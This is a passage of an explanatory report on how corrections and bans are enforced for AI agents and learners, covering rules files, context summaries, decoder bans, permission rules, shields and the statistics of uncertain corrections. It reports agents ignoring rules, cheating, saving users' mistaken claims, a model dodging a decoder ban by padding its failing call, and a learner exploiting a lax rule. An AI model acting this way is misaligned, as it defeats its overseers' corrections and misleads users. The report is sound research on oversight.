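Obeying a rule can also be the wrong choice. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents the same one-page file. One of its rules conflicted with the tasks as Dhuri had written them. Three agents followed the task, while the fourth followed the rule and lost about a third of its score on hidden tests. A developer writing for DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, had the more familiar problem of an agent that disregarded both its rules and its stored notes. The developer calls for enforcement, but also recommends putting the relevant rules at the top of each prompt, which the agent can still disregard.

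### Corrections in long sessions

A model can't follow a correction that is no longer in its context. When a long session fills the context, most coding agents write a summary of their work, discard the rest and continue from the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues checked what these summaries leave out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. Each summary builds on the one before, so a dropped rule rarely returns.

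The number of rules lost depended heavily on the model. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents, in which users had stated 269 constraints before the session was summarised. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the statements about what not to do or touch. An agent can often recover a lost requirement from the half-finished program on disk, but most corrections are "don'ts", which usually exist only in the conversation.

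In the experiment with the cheating rules, the cheating started before the first summary, so it did not start because a summary had dropped the rules. A developer can still easily prevent summaries from dropping corrections by storing the corrections in a separate file and adding them back to the context after every summary.

Stored notes also help agents across sessions. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, agents that had repaired a mistake and saved the lesson got the same task right the next time in 76.9% of cases, and both of the next two times in 67.3%. Agents that only retried did so in 52.4% and 42.9% of cases. Even with a saved lesson, about a third of the repairs failed within the next two encounters.

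If the stored note is wrong, it's better to correct it than to object in conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies personal agents that agree with a user's mistaken claim and save it. After the user spent two turns taking the claim back, the failure rate in later conversations on the same topic fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% for one agent and from 37.9% to 35.1% for another. Two turns of explicitly editing the notes lowered the overall failure rate from 35.3% to 29.9% and from 36.5% to 30.9%. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, so a user who asks for an edit should check that the agent made it.

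### Banning a string of tokens

A language model scores every possible next token, and a program called the decoder uses these scores to pick one. The decoder can set a token's score to $-\infty$, just as a mask does for the refund assistant's actions. Constrained decoding does this at every step to any token that would break a given grammar. The model then can't write a malformed tool call, but it can still write a well-formed call with the wrong content. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes a case in which the grammar kept a call well-formed but its file path was missing a character.

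Banning a whole call takes slightly more work. Suppose the supervisor rejects the call `approve_refund(order=1042, amount=40)`. The decoder blocks only the final token of this call, and only if all the preceding tokens match, because blocking the first token would also block every other refund. The model can still refund £39.99, since the ban covers only the exact call that was rejected.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

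*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) compared such a ban with instructions and with changes to the context. The corrections were error messages that the model saw when a tool call failed, and no person was involved. Error messages are usually consistent and immediate, so these results may not apply to a supervisor's objections.

The first part of the study used six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan took a correct tool call, introduced a typical mistake such as a missing argument, and measured how likely the model was to write the faulty call before and after adding a record of its failure to the context. Adding the record raised the probability of the faulty call from 0.06 to 0.54 among four candidates (the faulty call, the correct one and two other wrong ones).

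To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the software had received the call. Most of the increase remained, and the paper attributes 83% of the effect to the mere presence of the call in the text, which the models were copying. Neither more detailed error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

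In the second part, one model with half a billion parameters worked freely on 24 tasks, with up to six steps for each. It always chose the most probable token. The table shows the share of tasks it solved, the share of its failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failed action, and the share of runs that ended in a loop.

| What the program did after a failure | Tasks solved | Exact repeats | Ended in a loop |
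|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept the call and banned it in the decoder | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used both the description and the ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failure was the worst option because it restored the context that had produced the failure, and a model that always picks the most probable token writes the same call again when given the same context. In a run of six identical failures, five (83%) are repeats, so the 80% result is close to the maximum. A model that samples its tokens would vary more.

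The ban clearly reduced repeats but did not increase the number of solved tasks. About 18% of the model's actions were ordinary sentences where the program expected a tool call, and preventing repeats does not fix those. The instruction raised the number of solved tasks from ten to fourteen, but its effect on repeats was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the improvement, which may be unrelated to repetition.

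An exact ban should leave no repeats, but it can fail when two programs define an action differently, as the remaining 8% show. The decoder banned sequences of tokens, but Gumaan counted repeats in the text that the tools received. Different token sequences can produce the same text, and the length limit could cut off an answer before the banned final token. All the remaining repeats were malformed calls or unfinished sentences.

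The paper warns in its discussion that a banned model may reword its mistake, for instance by reordering arguments. The results table doesn't show this, since the repeat rates stay the same when reordered calls count as repeats. In one of the printed runs, though, the model got around the ban by keeping its failing call and adding pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Every attempt was technically new, so neither measure would count it as a repeat.

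### Larger models

Gumaan's larger models copied less than the smaller ones, but the largest had only 1.7 billion parameters. Woo and colleagues calculated the same measure for open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, leaving out one family that they couldn't score, and found the opposite effect on average. In Gumaan's models, the record of a failure raised the log-probability of the failed call by about 1.03 per token, which multiplies each token's probability by 2.8 on average. In the larger models, it lowered the log-probability by 0.45 per token in the smaller group and 0.52 in the larger one, though it still made a repeat more likely in about 12% of cases. The two studies used different tasks, so model size may not explain the whole difference, but Gumaan's main result doesn't hold for language models in general.

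Some of these models repeated a call too rarely. In these tests, the right response to a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, was to retry the same call. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of cases.

Deleting the failed call remained harmful for one family of models. When a tool permanently refused access, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) stopped calling it in 95% of cases if the failed call stayed in the context. If the program deleted the call and described the failure in the user's earlier message, the model stopped in only 2% of cases. If the program kept the call and added the same description in a new message after it, the model stopped in 100%.

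The position of a message affected the smaller Llama 3.1 far more than its content. When the failed call was deleted, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" did not stop the model in any of 60 cases. A new user message after the failed call stopped it in 59. An explicit prohibition can therefore fail completely, even in a model that can stop. Woo and colleagues tested only open models and always took the most probable token, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

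### Refusing a tool call

A permission rule acts after the model has written a tool call and before the call runs, regardless of how the model arrived at the call or which tokens it used. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) summarises how this works in Claude Code, based on the developer's documentation. A rule can allow a call, deny it or make the agent ask the user first, and it can apply to particular tools, commands, file paths or internet domains. A sandbox separately limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. According to the documentation, instructions in CLAUDE.md shape what the model attempts, while permission rules determine what the program allows.

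Yan examined how many of the rules that developers write could be enforced this way. A language model picked out 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files, and two security practitioners checked a sample of its decisions. Between about 4% and 16% of the rules had a built-in equivalent, depending on how strictly a match was defined. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Never run npm publish" by matching the command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because none inspects the content of a commit. The search missed about a third of the security rules in the files, so the percentages apply only to those it found.

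Most of the other rules may still be enforceable. Yan counted only controls that need no programming, but Claude Code also supports hooks, which run a developer's own code before a tool call. The refund shop could write a hook that looks up the order and refuses `approve_refund` if the shop has no receipt on file. The hook would have to read the shop's own records, because if it relied on an argument such as `has_receipt=true`, the model could get any refund through by filling in "true".

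Bans also have to be configured correctly. Yan notes that a list of allowed domains in Claude Code's sandbox blocks nothing unless the developer also switches on a strict mode.

Dhuri tested enforcement by placing a gate between the coding agents and a simulated service. With or without the rules file, the agents made too few forbidden requests to tell whether the file made any difference. The gate blocked all of these requests, which it could do because every request to the service passed through it. The shop would likewise need the same check on its voucher tool as on `approve_refund`.

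## When exclusion does harm: dead ends and mistaken corrections

A check that covers every route to an action still does harm if it blocks the wrong action. The step a supervisor sees go wrong may come too late for blocking it to help, and the supervisor may also be mistaken about it.

### Accidents that begin earlier

Shperberg and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a chain of states:

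$$s_1 \to s_2 \to s_3 \to \dots \to s_n.$$

Every state before the last offers two actions, and both lead to the next state. Reaching $s_n$ is an accident. As in the car crash described earlier, the correction should apply to the action that made the accident unavoidable, here the one that led into $s_1$, not to the last action before the accident.

Suppose the program always excludes the last action that the system was free to choose. The first two accidents remove both actions in $s_{n-1}$. With no allowed action left there, the program executes the fallback, which can't prevent the accident either, so the third accident removes an action in $s_{n-2}$. The exclusions continue back along the chain, one per accident, and reach the action that leads into $s_1$ after $2(n-1)+1$ accidents, or 19 for a chain of ten states. The never-repeat guarantee holds throughout, because no corrected pair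 is ever executed twice.

The refund shop can have a dead end too. Suppose the assistant writes to a customer without a receipt that a refund is on its way. If it then approves the refund, the supervisor objects that there was no receipt. If it asks for proof or refuses, the supervisor objects that it broke a promise. After three corrections the allowed set is empty, and the program passes these customers to staff, who have the same three bad options. The useful correction would have been to ban the promise.

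Causes are harder to find when an action leads to a bad outcome only occasionally. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) deals with this by limiting how often a policy may choose a treatment, according to its risk. It defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome follows whatever the later treatment. A bad outcome earns −1 and everything else earns 0, so a treatment's value $Q_D(s,a)$ is minus the probability of a bad outcome under the best possible later care. The probability of choosing the treatment has a ceiling of $1 + Q_D(s,a)$. If a bad outcome remains 80% likely, the ceiling is 20%, and if it is certain, the ceiling is zero, which excludes the treatment outright. The ceiling doesn't take the alternatives into account, though, and 20% would be far too high if a safe treatment were available.

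### Working backwards from the accident

Classical shields find dead ends in advance by working backwards through a model of the environment. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the model has to list every state that could come next, written $\mathrm{Succ}(s,a)$. Let $W_0$ contain all states except those that the designer has marked as unsafe. The program then repeats

$$W_{k+1} = \{s \in W_k : \text{some } a \in A_T(s) \text{ has } \mathrm{Succ}(s,a) \subseteq W_k\}$$

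until nothing changes. The first round drops every state that has no allowed action or whose allowed actions could all lead to an unsafe state. The next round drops the states whose allowed actions could all lead to a dropped state, and so on. Könighofer and colleagues call the set that remains the winning region. A lookahead shield permits an action only if all its possible successors are in this region.

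In the shop, the first round drops the state in which the assistant has promised a refund to a customer without a receipt. The state before the promise stays, because the assistant can still ask for proof or refuse, so the shield blocks only the promise. In the accident chain, the rounds drop $s_{n-1}$, then $s_{n-2}$, and eventually $s_1$, so the shield blocks entry to the chain without an accident having to happen first.

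The winning region is the largest set of states from which the system can keep the rule forever. Every state in it has an allowed action that stays inside, so the system never runs out of allowed actions there. From any state outside it, events can force a violation whatever the system does. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sketches a proof that such a shield blocks exactly the actions that leave the region. But an assistant can stay inside the region without getting anything done, for example by asking the same customer for proof every day. This is why the paper focuses on repairing a shield's rules so that the agent can still make progress.

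This algorithm's running time is proportional to the size of the model, so it can easily handle the million customer states that would overwhelm a supervisor. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle billions of states, but warn that real applications may need many more. A conversation with a language model has too many possible states to list.

The shield may also let the system into a dead end if its model omits something that can happen, and it blocks too much if the model treats very unlikely events as ordinary possibilities. Könighofer and colleagues show the second effect with a simulated delivery drone that the wind has a 5% chance of pushing off course. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps sent the drone on a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% let the drone fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and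 earned more reward than with the strict shield or with none.

A table of corrections can't replace the model, because it contains no information about where actions lead. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* learns the probabilities of events from experience, but the designer still has to supply the list of possible events. The shield must also look far enough ahead. In the paper's crossroads simulation, an agent whose shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead preferred a more rewarding but less safe route.

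A learned estimate of risk can replace the calculation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assumes that a failure follows within $H_{\max}$ steps of entering a dead end. The discounted cost of a dead end is then at least $\gamma^{H_{\max}-1}$, while the cost of a safe state is zero if the system acts as safely as possible from there. If the estimates are accurate, any threshold between these two values separates dead ends from safe states. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H_{\max} = 20$, the threshold has to be below 0.135. According to the paper, an earlier method misclassifies some safe but little-explored states as dead ends because it estimates risk from what the current task policy would do. If a program keeps the learner away from those states, the learner will not discover that they are safe.

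### Shields with and without lookahead

Balogh measured what lookahead adds in the water world. In this version, the water may be poisoned. The learner has two steps in which to serve a request, and replacing the water uses one of them. In a second simulated world, the learner had to answer a request without saying a harmful word. In both worlds, the learner received a reward of 60 per step for its own task. The table covers 162 starting situations, and some harm was unavoidable in 18 of them.

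| Control on the learner | Unsafe actions permitted | Episodes with avoidable harm | Average own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield with lookahead | 0 | 0 | 22.73 |
| Shield without lookahead | 18 | 18 | 35.52 |
| Learned gate | 0 | 0 | 22.73 |
| None | 453 | 144 | 68.67 |

All 18 failures of the shield without lookahead happened when the water was poisoned, two steps were left, and the learner spent the first on its own task. This harmed nobody at the time, but the remaining step wasn't enough to replace the water and serve it. The learner got more reward by skipping the replacement, so a designer who compared only rewards would have picked the worse shield. In the second world, the two shields made identical decisions. No episode lasted longer than two actions, so this is about the simplest possible test of lookahead.

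The learned gate, a neural network, made its decisions without using a model, although an exact model had supplied all its training labels. Balogh also found that testing can fail to reveal that a gate lacks lookahead. In another experiment, five learners used gates trained only on immediate harm. Four caused no avoidable harm, while the fifth caused it at a rate of 0.199 per step.

A gate can also fail because it lacks information. When the water is clean, the learner can safely use the first of two steps for its own task if one person is thirsty, but not if two are, because the remaining step is enough to serve only one. In a world of four people, a gate that registered only one request at a time permitted 96 unsafe actions.

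When every option does harm, Balogh's shield permits the least harmful one, so the learner leaves someone thirsty instead of poisoning them. A plain table of exclusions can't make this choice because it treats all corrected actions as equally bad. If a supervisor recorded how serious each mistake was, the fallback could use that ranking.

### How sure the supervisor has to be

Lookahead makes a mistaken correction more damaging. If the shop's manager wants the assistant to keep written promises, the ban on approving a promised refund was wrong, and it also led the shield to ban making the promise.

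Whether an uncertain correction justifies a ban depends on three quantities. Let $q$ be the probability that the correction is right, $H$ the harm of each repeat if it is right, and $B$ the loss each time the system passes up a good action if it is wrong. If the system repeats the action with a fixed probability $\rho$ whenever the situation comes up, its expected loss per occasion is

$$L(\rho) = qH\rho + (1-q)B(1-\rho) = (1-q)B + \rho\,\bigl[qH - (1-q)B\bigr].$$

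Exclusion means $\rho = 0$. If $qH > (1-q)B$, the bracket is positive and any chance of repeating makes the loss larger, so exclusion is best whatever that chance is. If the inequality goes the other way, the loss is smallest at $\rho = 1$ and the system should ignore the correction. A probability in between is never better than both extremes. The condition for exclusion is the same as

$$q > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

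If a wrongful refund costs the shop £40 and refusing a good one costs £10, excluding approvals is the better choice whenever the probability $q$ that the supervisor is right exceeds 0.2. At $q = 0.8$, excluding approvals loses £2 per request on average, while approving one request in ten loses £5. The inequality also gives the cut-off that Griffith and colleagues' formula does not specify. If feedback is right 80% of the time, one "wrong" gives $q = 0.8$ and two give about 0.94. If a wrongful refund costs only £1 and refusing a good one still costs £10, the cut-off rises to 0.91, so the program should wait for a second "wrong" before excluding approvals.

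By this calculation, a soft penalty has no advantage over exclusion, but the calculation leaves out two possible reasons to prefer the penalty.

A penalty may do less harm than exclusion if the repeats it allows happen where the action is worth most. Take $q = 0.8$ and $H = £40$ again, but let the cost of refusing a good refund be £5 for 99 of every 100 customers and £200 for the other. Excluding approvals loses £139 per 100 customers. Approving only the £200 customer's refund loses £131, while approving one customer's refund at random loses about £170. A penalty therefore helps if the reward leads the policy to approve the right customer's refund, and otherwise the same number of repeats does more harm than good. If the program can reliably recognise that customer, the designer could get the same benefit from a narrower ban.

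The other is that repeats may teach the system something. Suppose a single repeat would reveal for certain whether the correction was right, and the situation will come up $N$ more times. Compared with exclusion, the trial costs $qH - (1-q)B$ now. With probability $1-q$ it shows that the action was good, which saves $B$ on each later occasion. The trial is worthwhile if

$$(1-q)\,B\,(N+1) > qH.$$

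With the original figures of £40 and £10, a trial pays off if at least 16 more such requests will come. If the harm were £100,000, it would take about 40,000 requests. This is an argument for running one deliberate trial and then deciding, which a fixed penalty doesn't do. A policy with a 1% chance of repeating the action takes 100 requests on average to run its first trial, and it keeps repeating the action even if the trial proves the supervisor right. The policy also learns nothing from repeats if the harm is never recorded, as when nobody discovers that a refund was fraudulent.

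### No evidence from an action never taken

A ban prevents the system from finding out that the ban was wrong. Let $D$ be everything the shop records while the exclusion is in force. If $D$ contains no outcome of an approval, it is equally likely whether the correction was right or wrong, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid D) = \frac{q\,P(D \mid \text{right})}{q\,P(D \mid \text{right}) + (1-q)\,P(D \mid \text{wrong})} = q.$$

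The ban would produce a year without wrongful refunds even if every refused customer had been honest, so such a year doesn't show that the ban is needed, though the supervisor may think it does. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as complaints from refused customers or results from another shop without the ban.

Balogh shows that a learner can correct a faulty rule when it gets evidence. In this experiment, the supervising network's rule was too cautious in one place and too lax in another. A learner that kept the rule fixed kept both faults, while one that learned from what happened to the thirsty people corrected both. A third, which also learned from its own reward, corrected the excess caution but exploited the lax part in four runs out of five. Balogh proves that the second method converges for a table of values, but the proof assumes that every relevant action continues to supply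 evidence, which a permanent ban prevents. A gate that a program checks exhaustively and then protects from change also preserves any errors in its table. Balogh leaves open whether one learning rule can both repair mistakes and give a guarantee without an outside check.

A system can sometimes find a mistaken restriction without executing the blocked action. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026), a person steers a robot remotely while a program filters the commands. The system stores the command the person gave, the command the robot executed, and a video. Failed attempts then reveal filters that block a necessary preparatory movement, and the system rewrites the program between rounds. In a task where the robot had to stand a marker upright, removing a lag let it raise the marker in nine of the next ten attempts but exposed another problem, because the robot then knocked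 the marker over while letting go.

### Learning against prohibition

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare a prohibition with a learner that works out from experience how often people want a rule broken. In their model, many copies of an agent face the same situation, and each either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct. People then reward one of the two actions. Every copy that took the rewarded action produces new copies, and every copy that took the other action disappears.

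The learner starts with a prior belief about how often people will reward breaking the rule, and breaks it with a probability equal to its current estimate. Under a uniform prior, which treats every frequency as equally likely, this probability is $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ encounters in which people rewarded only compliance. Over 139 encounters, the expected number of violations is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{140} \approx 4.52.$$

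The total keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The table compares this learner with more cautious ones by the chance that a group of 100 copies survives 139 encounters. The middle column shows the results if people never reward breaking the rule, and the last column shows them if people reward it 5% of the time.

| Starting point | Violations if the rule is right | Survival if the rule is wrong 5% of the time |
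|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 4.52 | 0.92 |
| Prior worth 100 observations of compliance | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Prior worth 10,000 such observations | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 99% sure that the rule has no exceptions | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.001 |

Under the prohibition, the learner never breaks a correct rule, but if the rule is wrong 5% of the time, the prohibition is fatal after $1/0.05 = 20$ encounters on average. Choosing a soft rule doesn't by itself avoid the trade-off. A learner with a very strong prior in favour of the rule does almost as badly, and if the rule is soft enough for the learner to survive when it is wrong, the learner will also break it several times when it is right.

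The word "fatal" depends on the severe assumption that all copies face the same situation and that a copy leaves no successors if it refuses a task people wanted. In the shop example, this would mean deleting every copy of the assistant the first time it refused a good refund, so $B$ in the earlier inequality would be the value of everything the assistant would ever have done. A real shop would normally lose only a sale or a customer.

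Brennan and colleagues relax the assumption in an appendix, which changes the result. Suppose copies that refuse a wanted task keep a share $k$ of the successors they would otherwise have had, while copies that break the rule at the wrong time still leave none. Under the paper's formula, permanent refusal then gives the fastest long-run growth whenever people reward breaking the rule in at most a share $k$ of cases. If they reward it 5% of the time, a prohibition is the best policy as long as refusing copies keep at least one twentieth of their successors. A prohibition is also best at any frequency below one half if each copy serves a different customer whose wishes are independent of the others', because refusals then never eliminate all the copies at once.

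Their learner also has an advantage over most real systems because it observes which action people would have rewarded even when it took the other one, so it doesn't have to break the rule to learn that the rule is wrong. For the relaxed model, the appendix describes a learner that refuses every time, keeps count, and acts only once the estimated frequency passes the threshold. The shop could do the same if someone reviewed a sample of refused requests and recorded which ones deserved a refund.

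The prohibition has one advantage that doesn't depend on the survival assumption. After 100 encounters in which people rewarded only compliance, Brennan and colleagues move the learner to a training environment that rewards only finishing the task. With a uniform prior, the learner is more likely than not to break the rule within 12 further encounters, whereas the prohibition holds indefinitely.

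### When managers' rules become masks

In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested how much human rules help or harm when a program enforces them as masks. They trained PPO agents on three simulated business problems.

In a car factory's paint shop, the agent rearranged cars in a buffer to reduce colour changes. Some masks forced moves that are provably optimal whenever they are possible, and another enforced a rule of thumb. The full set of masks roughly halved colour changes with the largest buffer but made almost no difference with the smallest.

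The second problem contains a dead end. The agent could switch off the air conditioning to keep electricity use below a limit, but only three times a day. If it used all three early, it couldn't respond to a later peak. Agents without a mask failed on all 100 test days at every level of forecast error. A mask that allowed switching off only when the forecast was high raised the success rate to 100% with perfect forecasts and 61% with moderate errors. With a forecast threshold half as high or lower, the mask didn't help.

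In the third problem, the agent ordered stock. One mask kept its orders close to those of a standard rule, and the other kept them at least as large as the rule suggested. The rule becomes optimal as lost sales become extremely expensive. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item and delivery times varied, the masks reduced the average cost from 8.31 to 7.93 and 8.11. When a lost sale cost no more than storage, they raised it from 3.27 to 3.56 and 3.79. The researchers used the rule's best setting for each cost, so bad tuning did not cause the increase. They trained one agent per setting, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

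The inventory result also shows how an exclusion can become outdated. A manager would have been right to forbid small orders when lost sales were expensive, but the same mask would start to cost money if lost sales became less expensive. Stappert and colleagues call for masks that adjust as the agent learns. Such masks would lose some of the permanence that makes an exclusion reliable.

### Ways to revise an exclusion

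*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends reassessing old safety labels against a robot's current sensors and dynamics. Doing this for a table of corrected pairs requires a way to remove entries. Removing entries weakens the guarantee that the policy will never repeat a corrected action, and how it weakens depends on the removal method.

The simplest way to undo a mistaken correction is for a person to release the banned pair. The guarantee that the system never executes the action then holds only from the correction until the release. Each release also raises the limit on the total number of corrections by one, because the supervisor may have to correct the same pair again. With a lookahead shield, the program also has to recompute the winning region, which can lift other bans. For example, once the manager allows the assistant to honour written promises, the assistant can also make them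 again, which the manager may not have intended. The learner must not be able to release a pair itself, or it could undo the ban. The supervisor also needs something to prompt a review of old bans, such as a log of how often each one changed what the assistant did and which customers complained.

With an expiry date, nobody has to remember the entry, but the guarantee lasts only until that date. If the correction was right and the supervisor renews it after each repeat, a 90-day ban allows up to 40 repeats in ten years. Doubling the period at each renewal reduces this to five, on days 90, 270, 630, 1,350 and 2,790. Each repeat serves as the deliberate trial described above, so expiry suits mistakes that do little harm and show up quickly. It is a poor choice where one repeat would be a disaster, or where nobody will be watching when the ban ends. Könighofer and colleagues' convergence result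 also requires a shield that doesn't change, so it doesn't cover a table whose entries keep expiring and returning.

A second person can confirm a correction before it becomes permanent. If the two judge independently, this works like the second "wrong" in the example above, which raised $q$ from 0.8 to about 0.94. The gain is smaller if both rely on the same incomplete record. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes an automated version, in which one AI component proposes corrections and a reviewer must approve them before the system stores them as constraints.

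If the ban takes effect only after a second person confirms the correction, the system can repeat the mistake in the meantime, and if that reviewer wrongly rejects the correction, there is never any protection against the mistake. The program can instead impose the ban at once and lift it only if the reviewer rejects the correction, which extends the guarantee to the waiting period. The earlier inequality also applies to this period, so a provisional ban is better whenever $qH > (1-q)B$.

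Testing an excluded action in simulation provides evidence without harming real customers. The program lets the policy try the action only in the simulator. The ban stays in force for real customers, so the test doesn't break the never-repeat guarantee. If a good result leads the program to lift the ban for them too, the outcome depends on how well the simulator matches the shop. For example, if simulated customers never lie about having lost their receipts, approving would look harmless.
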